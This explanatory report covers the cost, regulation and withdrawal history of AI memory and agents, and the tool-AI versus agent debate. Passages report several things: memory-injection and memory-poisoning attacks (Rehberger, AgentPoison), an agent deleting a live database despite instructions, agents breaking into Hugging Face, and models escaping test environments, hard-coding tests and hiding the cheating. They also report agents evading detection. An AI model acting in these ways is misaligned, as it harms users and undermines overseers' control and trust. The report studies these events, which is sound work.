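Companies report large savings in the cost of memory and agents. The last column shows how much more work the same budget would buy.

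| What became cheaper | Reported change | Work for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory for free users | About a fifth of the computing | 5 times as much |
| Opus 5.5 on a long coding benchmark | 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 | 4.5 times as much |
| Opus 5.5 on typical workloads | 40% less than Opus 5 | 1.7 times as much |
| GPT-6.2 Sol on harder everyday tasks | About a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra | 7 times as much |

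The first saving directly affected adoption. OpenAI says it could only then offer free users a version of its dreaming memory that was good enough and practical to run at that scale.

The companies measured all these savings themselves. OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra uses LifeVal, its own test of tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Sol is also a smaller, cheaper kind of model than Astra, so part of the saving comes from switching models rather than from making the same one more efficient.

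Anthropic says that long tasks have benefited most from cheaper AI. One likely reason is that small improvements in reliability compound over many steps. If a model gets 99% of steps right instead of 98%, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake rises from 36% to 61%. The cost per solved task then falls by 40%, even if each attempt costs the same. For a ten-step task, the same improvement lowers the cost by only 10%.

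### What a $20 plan can pay for

Suppose an agent on a $20 monthly plan runs once an hour, or 720 times in 30 days. The company gets about 2.8 cents of revenue per run, which has to cover the model, the agent's cloud computer and everything else.

A run that reads 10,000 tokens of notes and new messages and writes 500 costs 2.5 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 5 cents on Opus 5.5 and 12.5 cents on Fable 5.1, at the prices Sacra lists. Anthropic charges its customers these prices, so a company running its own models may pay less.

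| How the agent runs | Runs per month | Model cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour on Fable 5.1 | 720 | $90.00 |
| Every hour on Opus 5.5 | 720 | $36.00 |
| Every hour on Sonnet 5.5 | 720 | $18.00 |
| Five times a day on Opus 5.5 | 150 | $7.50 |
| Five times a day, with 130 runs on Sonnet and 20 on Fable | 150 | $5.75 |

Letting the agent sleep saves the most in this example. An ordinary program, rather than a model, can check the fare every hour for almost nothing and wake the agent only when the fare drops. Sleeping also saves on hosting. Anthropic's agent service charges $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, in addition to tokens. An agent that was active all month would cost $57.60 in hosting, while 150 one-minute runs would cost 20 cents.

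The last row shows what a company gains by sending easy tasks to a cheaper model. Sonnet could read a routine email from an airline, and Fable could take over when a cancelled flight affects three other bookings. OpenAI similarly uses the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra for some of a Dot's tasks. The saving depends on recognising which tasks are easy. If the cheaper model misreads the cancellation, the user may have to pay for a new ticket.

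A company can also ration use. If it allowed each subscriber $15 of model costs a month, an agent that ran hourly on Fable would use up the allowance in five days.

Always-on agents make flat pricing harder. On a flat-price chatbot plan, people who rarely use the chatbot help pay for those who use it all day. An agent that runs every hour uses computing power even when its owner is asleep or on holiday, so a plan has fewer light users to balance the heavy ones.

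### Rationing and losses in practice

SpaceX ran into this problem with Grok Bot in the autumn of 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that a user asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to reset an allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". Forlini understood Musk to mean that SpaceX was giving each user less computing power, so people reached their limits sooner.

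Demand for Grok Bot was growing, with 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, and Musk said that each was using it more per week. On a flat plan, that growth adds more to costs than to revenue. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, so running Grok Bot uses capacity it could otherwise rent out.

Other companies have described similar costs. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called Dots "on the compute heavy side" when they were limited to the $100 plan. Mark Zuckerberg said Muse was costly to run and that Meta expected to make it ten times more efficient within a year. Fry also expected costs to fall, and by December OpenAI said costs had fallen enough to include Dots in the $20 plan. It didn't publish the cost of running a Dot.

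OpenAI's losses don't reveal that cost either. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the company's projected cash burn for the year at $45 billion, about 80% above an earlier forecast. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, the main causes are huge computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device, so the total doesn't measure how much OpenAI subsidises agents. It does show how much the company depends on growth. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

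Anthropic is closer to covering its costs than OpenAI, with a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million compared with about $13.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes Anthropic's loss, which followed a second-quarter profit of $974 million, to computing power it bought on short contracts. Even a company with mostly usage-based revenue can lose money if it has to buy extra capacity quickly.

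Money may not be enough to get that capacity. Forlini describes widespread local opposition to data centres in the United States, which could slow permits or stop projects.

### The cost of checking

Cheaper models do little to reduce the cost of checking their work. Suppose a company pays $2.70 for an agent to complete a task, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing the result. The review costs $15, bringing the total to $17.70. If the model became 78% cheaper, the total would fall by only 12%, to $15.59.

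Failures raise the cost further. If one result in five is unusable, the company pays for five attempts and five reviews to get four good results, so each good result costs about $22. A more reliable agent could save more than a cheaper one, especially if the company trusted it enough to check only some of the results. Automatic tests can have the same effect.

Errors can also become more common as a task goes on. Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* cites LongDS-Bench, on which the best model averaged 48% accuracy and did nearly 47 percentage points worse in late turns than in early ones. This is one benchmark from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. Cordle argues that businesses won't accept open-ended bills for agents if people have to keep correcting their mistakes.

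### What would survive without subsidies?

Subsidies are hard to measure because companies don't publish what each agent costs to run. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester describes AI use as "still partially subsidized" and expects investors to push Anthropic towards firmer prices now that it is a public company. Musk's comment about Grok Bot is more direct evidence, but it concerns one product at one time.

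Companies would probably keep persistent memory, because it costs little per message. Reading a 1,000-token profile with each of 300 messages would cost 60 cents a month at Sonnet's price, plus the cost of writing and updating the profile. Companies might give free users a smaller memory, as OpenAI already does, but removing memory entirely would save little and make the product noticeably worse.

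Self-editing of skill files would probably survive too, since it needs only an occasional review and a short text edit. A good edit may save money by preventing repeated failures. Rewriting the harness can cost far more. The public Ouroboros experiment cost almost $700 a day in model use, although that included conversations with users.

The prospects for continual learning depend on whether a company updates one shared model or separate weights for each person. With a shared model like Cursor's, each new customer helps pay for the same training. Separate weights would not spread the cost this way. No leading assistant is known to have them, though, so there is no subsidised product to lose.

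Long-running autonomy is the most exposed to price rises, but mainly in consumer subscriptions. Business customers who pay by use already pay more when an agent works longer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, which suggests this kind of business can cover its computing costs. Business use could still shrink if prices rose. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were already questioning their AI bills, and quoted one chief executive who called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential".

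Consumers would be harder to charge. Nearly all consumers who pay for AI are on plans of $30 a month or less, and 凤凰网 reports an estimate that a 10% price rise would cut paying users by 46%. A company that lost its subsidies would therefore do better to limit how often an agent runs than to raise prices. An agent could still check for cheap flights, but it would run less often and use its best model only for difficult decisions.

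Further efficiency gains could make those limits unnecessary. If the tenfold improvement Meta hopes for applied to the hourly agent on Fable, the agent's monthly model cost would fall from $90 to $9, which a $20 plan could cover. But if users then gave the agent three times as much work, the cost would rise to $27 and the plan would lose money again.

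## Has any of these properties been withheld, withdrawn or restricted by law?

Companies and regulators have held back products with these properties several times since 2016. Most of the products later returned, usually with an extra choice for the user. The lasting restrictions mainly protect children. The main laws in the European Union, the United States and China set conditions on the four properties but don't ban them for adults.

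### Products that companies pulled back

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages, and never relaunched it. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack by some of those users. Some of the worst messages came from people telling Tay to repeat their words, so learning was only part of the problem. Microsoft launched a more cautious chatbot, Zo, that December.

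In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after four days because the model had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's release notes, the update changed when the model saved memories and made it more proactive in guiding conversations. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. ChatGPT kept its memory throughout, and nine days after the withdrawal OpenAI brought a broader version of the memory feature to Europe.

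Microsoft retreated further on Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves searchable images of the user's screen. It announced Recall in May 2024 for a new line of PCs. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* describes a backlash from security professionals and privacy advocates over the early version, which left passwords and financial information in unsecured text files.

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would be off by default and that users would have to confirm their identity to search their snapshots. Five days before the planned launch on 18 June, Microsoft postponed the general release and limited the first version to volunteer testers. An employer's administrator could block Recall but couldn't turn it on for an employee.

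Recall returned in 2025 with encrypted snapshots, and it was still off unless the user turned it on. Windows Central's *You won* later reported that Microsoft was rethinking the feature again. By October 2026 Microsoft was testing an alternative called Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. Users have to install it themselves and choose what to put in it. Public criticism changed the default and the design, but Microsoft kept working on a searchable memory for Windows.

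### Why Europe often gets them later

OpenAI and Google have repeatedly launched memory and agents elsewhere before offering them in Europe.

| Feature | Available elsewhere | Available in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories, for Plus subscribers | April 2024 | Apparently by September 2024 |
| ChatGPT's chat-history memory, for Plus and Pro | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025, off by default |
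| Operator, OpenAI's browser agent | January 2025 | 13 March 2025 |
| Dots, for Pro | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Gemini Spark, now called Gemini Tasks | More than 160 countries by July 2026 | Not yet |
| Gemini's Personal Intelligence | Most countries | Not yet |

The date in the first row is the least certain. Windows Report's *ChatGPT Plus subscribers get access to Memory* confirms that the 2024 launch left out Europe and Korea. The evidence for Memory's arrival in Europe is a post in the forum thread *When memory will be aviable in Europe?*, where miicat_47 (2024) reported getting access on 5 September. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) gives a firmer date for Operator, which reached the EU three weeks after a wider expansion that excluded the EU.

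OpenAI released ChatGPT's chat-history memory later in Europe than elsewhere and made it opt-in there. Maginative's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember Your Past Conversations* attributes the delay in April 2025 to additional regulatory review. When the feature reached Europe four weeks later, subscribers had to turn it on in their settings. Free users in Europe saw a prompt in June asking whether they wanted it. Elsewhere, OpenAI upgraded everyone who already had memory enabled.

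Some ChatGPT and Codex features were unavailable in the EU in mid-2026. In July 2026, ChatGPT's memory worked there but could not draw on uploaded files or Gmail, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) describes Record & Replay, which turns a workflow that a user demonstrates into a skill file for Codex. The feature's first release, in June 2026, excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

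Google has kept Personal Intelligence and Tasks out of Europe for longer. Google's page *Personal Intelligence* describes the feature as optional and excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from its global release. Simons (2026) reports in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that Google extended Tasks from six countries to 184 more markets in early December. Free users can now ask Gemini to make purchases or phone businesses. A Google executive said the company hoped to enable Tasks in Europe next.

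Privacy law may not be the only reason Google withheld Spark. Simons describes it as the apparent reason, but TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) notes that Google gave none. The article points to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. Under a settlement with the European Commission, Google must let rival assistants on Android match the functions of its own by July 2027. If Google offers no agent in Europe, it has fewer functions there that it must let rivals match.

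Apple made a similar dispute public. Its rebuilt Siri will not launch in the EU with iOS 27, and Apple blames demands that rival assistants get the same access to the phone. The cause is a disagreement between Apple and the Commission about competition, and neither side argues that the assistant itself is too dangerous.

Regulators have intervened more directly over training on personal data. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis to train on it. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with age checks and a form for objecting to training. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead in May 2025 with its own objection form. Both companies kept the ability to retrain on user data, but people in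 Europe gained a way to opt out.

### Limits for children and workplaces

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, partly in response to outside pressure. In the meantime, it limited their chats to two hours a day and introduced age checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as a continuing restriction. Teenagers can still use the service's other features, and the ban does not apply to adults.

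ChatGPT has milder limits. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and turn off memory, set quiet hours or exclude the teenager's chats from training. The teenager has to accept the link, so these controls protect only families that set them up. No one under 18 is allowed to use Dots.

Employers can refuse a feature for their whole staff. ChatGPT's healthcare version leaves the newest memory system off by default. American health privacy law requires a special contract with companies that handle patient data, and OpenAI's contract doesn't cover the new memory system, so OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using it. On the ordinary Enterprise plan, however, administrators who don't want Dots now have to opt out.

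### Harms that could prompt another withdrawal

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that malicious content could plant false memories in ChatGPT. In his demonstration, a planted memory made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outsider. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out but didn't withdraw the memory feature.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues measured a similar weakness in three agents, which handled driving, factual questions and health records (*AgentPoison*, 2024). They added malicious entries to the agents' memory or reference material. With less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by no more than about 1%. A company that monitored only normal performance would probably miss such an attack. But the researchers could write to the agents' memory or reference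 material, which an outsider can't always do with a commercial product.

Memory can also make an assistant agree too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without this context. User profiles like those that memory features write had the largest effect, increasing excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was artificial and unrelated to the user, so personal information doesn't explain the whole effect. The sample is small, and the companies have since replaced the models.

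An agent that works unsupervised can cause damage that the user can't easily undo. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it not to make changes. Replit kept the agent on sale, but responded by separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent could plan without acting.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on more than 350 tasks with real tools, including a browser and a file system. In tasks where something could go wrong, the models behaved unsafely between 51% and 73% of the time. The researchers designed many of the tasks to tempt or mislead the agents, so these figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They also predate the models behind Dots and Muse.

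In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour. The agents weren't available to customers. OpenAI still launched Dots, its always-on agent product, about two months later. Its ChatGPT release notes from late September and October list no agent feature withdrawn because of the incident, though the company may have changed its safeguards without mentioning it there.

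### What the law bans and what it regulates

Most of the relevant rules allow these properties if the company meets certain conditions. Outright bans mostly cover manipulation and how companies treat children.

| Rule | What it bans | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | None of the four properties | A legal basis for using personal data; access and deletion on request; safeguards for important automated decisions |
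| EU AI Act | Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Human oversight and controls on learning, for high-risk systems |
| New York's chatbot law, from 1 January 2027 | Twelve kinds of companion feature for under-18s | Age checks |
| California's laws of September 2026 | No known ban on any of the four; they limit children's chatbot sessions | Risk assessments and independent audits |
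| US federal children's privacy law | None of the four properties | A parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | None of the four properties | A legal basis for using personal data; separate consent for sensitive data; deletion in some cases |

The GDPR has the most direct effect on memory. If the travel assistant has stored a user's passport details and a note about a medical condition, the company needs a legal basis for keeping both, and the law sets stricter conditions for the medical note. The user can ask to see this data and, in many circumstances, have it deleted. The company must also choose defaults that limit data use to what is necessary for each purpose, which may help explain why OpenAI left chat-history memory off in Europe.

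The GDPR's right to erasure gives companies another reason to store what an AI remembers about a user in written notes rather than in model weights trained for that user, because notes are much easier to delete.

The GDPR also limits some decisions that software makes alone. If an agent rejected a loan application without human involvement, the applicant could usually demand that a person review the decision. The rule covers only decisions with serious effects, so it would rarely apply to cancelling a restaurant booking.

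The AI Act explicitly mentions learning after release, but its detailed duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A person must be able to oversee such a system and stop it. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which the system's own biased output influences what it does next. The provider can describe planned changes in the original safety assessment, but a substantial change outside that plan requires a new assessment.

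The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would be hard to reconcile with an agent that freely rewrote its own rules for rejecting applicants, but they probably wouldn't apply to one that rewrote its rules for booking flights. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

In the United States, states have done more than Congress. Violations of New York's ban on "unsafe" chatbot behavior with children could lead to damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of a chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California requires developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. California's September package also limits children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California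 enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so these laws may face federal opposition.

New York's law comes closest to banning a use of memory. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, lists simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before among the restricted features. Brinsa also argues that the law can cover general-purpose assistants, and that a provider must give every user the child's version until it has established that the user is an adult. If Brinsa is right, an adult in New York who refused an age check could lose part of an assistant's memory.

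Providers will have to offer users at least one way to prove their age without a government-issued ID and delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. This is one commentator's reading of a law that is not yet in force, and courts or regulators may interpret it more narrowly.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. The draft would allow memory and long use, but services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them delete past conversations, and get a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companionship services.

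Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities, citing security, had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The warning would keep this self-editing agent out of some sensitive workplaces but leave it available to the public.

### How often a refusal has lasted

In twelve of the cases above, a company or regulator held back a whole product or feature. This count excludes Record & Replay because its later availability in Europe is unclear. Seven of the twelve came back or arrived late: Recall, ChatGPT in Italy, Meta's training on public posts and OpenAI's four European launches. Tay and Character.AI's open-ended chats for minors did not return. Google's two features and Apple's rebuilt Siri are still unavailable in the EU, though Google hopes to bring Tasks there.

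These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the count can't be used to estimate how often such properties return in general. The count also excludes products that companies abandoned over legal risk before announcing them. Cuts made to save money, such as tighter limits on Grok Bot, are different because nobody had judged the property unacceptable.

Companies withheld these properties longest where the harm was obvious or the users were children. Tay's posts were public, and Microsoft had little to lose by ending an experiment that earned no money. Character.AI is a stronger example of giving up something profitable, because it stopped offering its main service to children who wanted it, though it kept the service for adults.

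Some products returned in a changed form. Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default, but later made it opt-in. OpenAI's chat-history memory took only four weeks to reach European subscribers, but it was off by default. If most people leave settings alone, that default could keep far more people from using memory than the delay did. OpenAI has not published how many Europeans turned it on.

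These cases are therefore good evidence that public criticism and law can change when a profitable feature becomes available, how it is set by default and who may use it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a society could do without such a feature altogether. None of these governments has tried to ban persistent memory or long-running agents for all adults, so the features that returned mostly did so because companies met conditions, not because they defeated a ban.

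## Does the spread of these properties show that agentic AI cannot be avoided?

The spread of the four properties shows that competing companies will build and sell agents when nothing stops them. It is much weaker evidence that people need agents, and almost no evidence about whether governments could restrict them. People often treat these questions as one when they argue about whether agentic AI can be avoided.

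### Three meanings of "avoidable"

Saying that agentic AI can be avoided could mean that tool AI could do most of what people want, that companies would choose to build tool AI instead, or that a society could require them to. One of these can be true while the others are false. For decades most petrol contained lead, because refiners found it a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. The sale of leaded petrol at nearly every filling station was good evidence of what refiners would choose, but motorists could manage without the lead, and governments eventually banned it in petrol for cars.

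| Claim | What would count against it | What the spread of agents adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI could do most of what people want | People do much worse with a good tool than with an agent | A little |
| Companies would choose tool AI | Companies sell agents when they could sell tools | A lot |
| A society could require tool AI | Serious bans fail or cost more than people will accept | Almost nothing, since no government has tried one |

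OpenAI's decision to include Dots in its $20 plan, for example, is direct evidence of what companies choose, but it doesn't show how many subscribers need a Dot. Some could use tool AI instead, such as a price tracker that emails the traveller when the Oslo fare drops below €200 and leaves the purchase to them. The tracker fails only if the fare disappears before the traveller reads the email, and a product launch doesn't show how often that happens.

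### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent with its own goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument, which starts from Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't rewarded for tricking the driver into accepting a route.

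Karnofsky divided the work of such software into two steps. It first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then either reports the result or carries out the action. The travel assistant ranks flights from Lisbon to Oslo, and then a tool would show the ranking, while an agent would buy the top flight. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps and so leave out the buying. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of AI with general abilities.

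Today's agents fit this description well. The model outputs the name of a tool and the harness runs it, so deleting the purchase command turns the travel assistant back into tool AI. But anyone with a capable model can just as easily turn it into an agent by adding a loop and a few commands, which weakens Karnofsky's case.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that an AI would have to be an agent to improve itself. He replied that programmers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. He also anticipated the objection that gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could recommend what data to collect and let people decide, although they might skip some of those reviews once the tool had proved reliable. Experienced Claude Code users do something similar when they turn on automatic approval.

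The remaining objection was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky didn't rule this out, but said the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His case is therefore mostly about what tool AI could do, and evidence that companies prefer to sell agents doesn't refute it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to find a good answer among countless bad ones. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* treats Karnofsky's proposal as a planning "Oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do and doesn't modify itself. *Tools want to become agents* raises the simpler problem that the best plan a tool can find may be to put the AI in charge. If a traveller asks how to reach Oslo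 for less than €200, an accurate answer might be "let me watch the fare and buy as soon as it drops".

The traveller can still say no, but a person's approval protects them only if they understand what they are approving. A commenter on Karnofsky's argument imagined someone pressing Enter to approve a tool's plan for peace on earth, with only crickets left alive two years later.

### Drexler's services

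K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a different case for avoiding the most dangerous agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, driving, engineering design and the development of new services. A translation system could know a great deal about history and chemistry and still only translate text, within a limited time and budget. Drexler argues that such a collection could do anything useful that a single self-modifying agent could, so there would be little practical reason to build the agent.

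Part of the argument is that software can separate learning from doing, which people can't. A developer can train a system, test it, freeze it and distribute copies, then pool experience from all of them. If 100,000 self-driving cars each cover 30 miles a day, the developer collects three million miles of data daily and every car can benefit from the next update, while a car that learned only from its own trips would fall far behind.

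Drexler argues against open-ended agents that rewrite themselves, but the services Drexler proposes include agents with stable, limited jobs. Many products that companies market as agents in 2026 are therefore compatible with the proposal. A coding agent that fixes a bug, runs the tests and stops provides a bounded service. So does the insurance system in Pan and colleagues' interviews, which always does the same three tasks in the same order.

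Other products fit Drexler's proposal badly. A Dot that looks for useful work in its owner's apps has no fixed task and no obvious stopping point. Drexler also wanted developers to test a stable product before releasing it, but OpenClaw and Hermes Agent revise their own skill files after release, so the developer may never have tested the version a person is using.

### Gwern's economic argument

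The writer Gwern disagrees with both Karnofsky and Drexler. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay mostly written before ChatGPT, argues that agents will beat tools in the market and will also be more intelligent. Either claim could be true without the other.

The economic premise rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which the AI works for 90 and a person checks the result for 10. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its part takes nine minutes, and the person accounts for more than half of the 19-minute total. Even an instant AI could not bring the job below ten minutes, so better AI strengthens the incentive to remove the person.

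Gwern's best example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games. Gwern also cites high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to firms that didn't.

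Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, argued early in this debate that even if someone built a safe tool, there would always be an incentive to build a system that could act without human involvement, because it would pursue its builder's goals more effectively. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that today's companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

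The commercial record mostly supports this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all offer agents, and long tasks use more of the tokens that companies charge for. But most businesses in Pan and colleagues' survey still had a person intervene within ten steps. People in these businesses still correct more errors than they cause, which was no longer true in chess in 2007. Checking can cost several times as much as the AI's work, so businesses have good reason to drop it, but only once the agent is reliable.

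Companies also want agents they can control. A trading firm doesn't benefit from a fast system that loses money. This helps explain why a Dot can search by itself but needs its owner's approval to buy something. Economic pressure favours more autonomy where mistakes do little damage or are easy to detect. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption in other areas.

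### Do agents also learn and reason better?

Gwern's other premise has a short proof. An agent can match any tool by only answering, and it can do better when some other action would help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

The size of the advantage depends on the task. Suppose the travel assistant needs to find the highest fare a user would accept, somewhere between €100 and €300, to within €2. If it learned only from the user's reactions to random fares, it might need a hundred or more. If it could choose its questions, it could start at €200 and halve the range each time, and seven questions would be enough (€200 / 2⁷ ≈ €1.56). Gwern describes many such choices, including which part of an input to examine, how long to keep computing, and which examples to train on.

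AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more striking case. It learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that never appeared in the records, and became better than any human player.

These examples use the word "agent" loosely, however. A network that chooses which words in a sentence to examine is not acting in the outside world, as it would be if it booked a flight or sent an email. AlphaGo learned by acting, but a person placed its stones on the board when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Developers can train a system through trial and error and then use it only for advice, just as Drexler separates learning from doing. Gwern's premise therefore supports agent-like training more than it supports letting the finished product act alone.

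Language models also weaken the strongest form of the premise. They gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing their training data. Reinforcement learning then added a great deal, especially in programming, but Gwern's essay gives the impression that tools trained on fixed data would fall behind much sooner than they did.

LongMemEval-V2 provides the best direct test. In it, a coding agent that chose its own searches did much better than a conventional search system. The task was only to answer questions, so this is good evidence that agency can improve reasoning as well as action. But the agent needed only permission to search files, which a company could offer in a product that leaves every outside action to the user.

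### The premises and the four properties

| Property | Do agents win in the market? | Do agents learn or reason better? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Weak evidence, because ordinary chat has it too | Weak evidence, because a tool can use the same notes |
| Continual learning | Weak evidence; Cursor's Tab only suggests edits | Some evidence that live feedback helps, but Cursor runs the training |
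| Self-editing | Little evidence, because nobody has published how many users keep it on | Clear gains on practised tasks, smaller ones on unfamiliar tasks |
| Long-running autonomy | The best evidence, from business spending and the demand for personal agents | Some evidence from tasks that require searching and testing |

Persistent memory has spread furthest of the four properties, but it is the weakest evidence that agents are unavoidable. A chatbot that remembers a user's dislike of overnight layovers is still tool AI if it only recommends flights. The fact that memory is on by default is also weak evidence that a product needs it, since a company may turn a feature on because users asked for it, because it hopes they will stay longer, or because a rival did so. Europeans could use ChatGPT with chat-history memory off by default, so the product evidently works without it.

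Continual learning supports Drexler's view more than Gwern's. The shared updates to Cursor's Tab work much like those of the self-driving cars. Learning happens in Cursor's training process, while the model a programmer uses stays fixed until the next release.

Self-editing is closer to what Gwern had in mind, because the agent uses its actions to change how it will act later. But the largest gains in Lee's experiments were much smaller on unfamiliar benchmarks than on the tasks used to develop the edits, and many edits make agents worse. A company with a good test and a careful engineer could get some of the same benefit by having a tool propose edits for approval, as Warp does.

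Long-running autonomy is the only one of the four properties that a person can't easily reproduce by using a tool repeatedly. Someone could check the Oslo fare every morning, but not every few minutes for three weeks. Long-running autonomy is therefore the best evidence that tool AI couldn't do everything people want. But it is still optional in consumer assistants, and most uninterrupted runs in Claude Code are short.

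### Can an agent emerge that nobody chose to build?

Memory alone, such as a stored list of facts about a traveller, gives a system neither goals nor actions it can take. LawZero, a nonprofit that develops non-agentic AI, includes both among its three pillars of agency, calling them goal-directedness and affordances.

The risk may come from combining features. For example, one team might add memory to the travel assistant so that users don't have to repeat themselves, another add fare alerts, a third let the assistant rebook cancelled flights, and a fourth let it revise its skill files. Each change is modest and sensible, but together they produce an assistant that remembers what the user accepted, starts running without being asked, spends money and changes its own rules about when to do so. The company could build an agent this way without ever discussing whether to build one.

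Drexler anticipated this, warning that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He saw no clear line between a safe collection of services and an unsafe agent, and called for more research on how to avoid moving from one to the other. Anthropic's merger of chat memory with Cowork's memory is a mild example of features combining, but Anthropic had already built Cowork as an agent, and OpenAI and Meta launched Dots and Muse deliberately. The deployed products have features that could combine into an unintended agent, but none is yet a clear case of one.

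Yudkowsky and Soares think the more important source of unwanted agency is training. They argue that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped a test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating. The training had rewarded this behavior, though nobody at Anthropic had asked for it.

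Cursor's Composer, a commercial product, similarly learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid a penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018 and founded LawZero, describes more serious incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He reports that in 2026 agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

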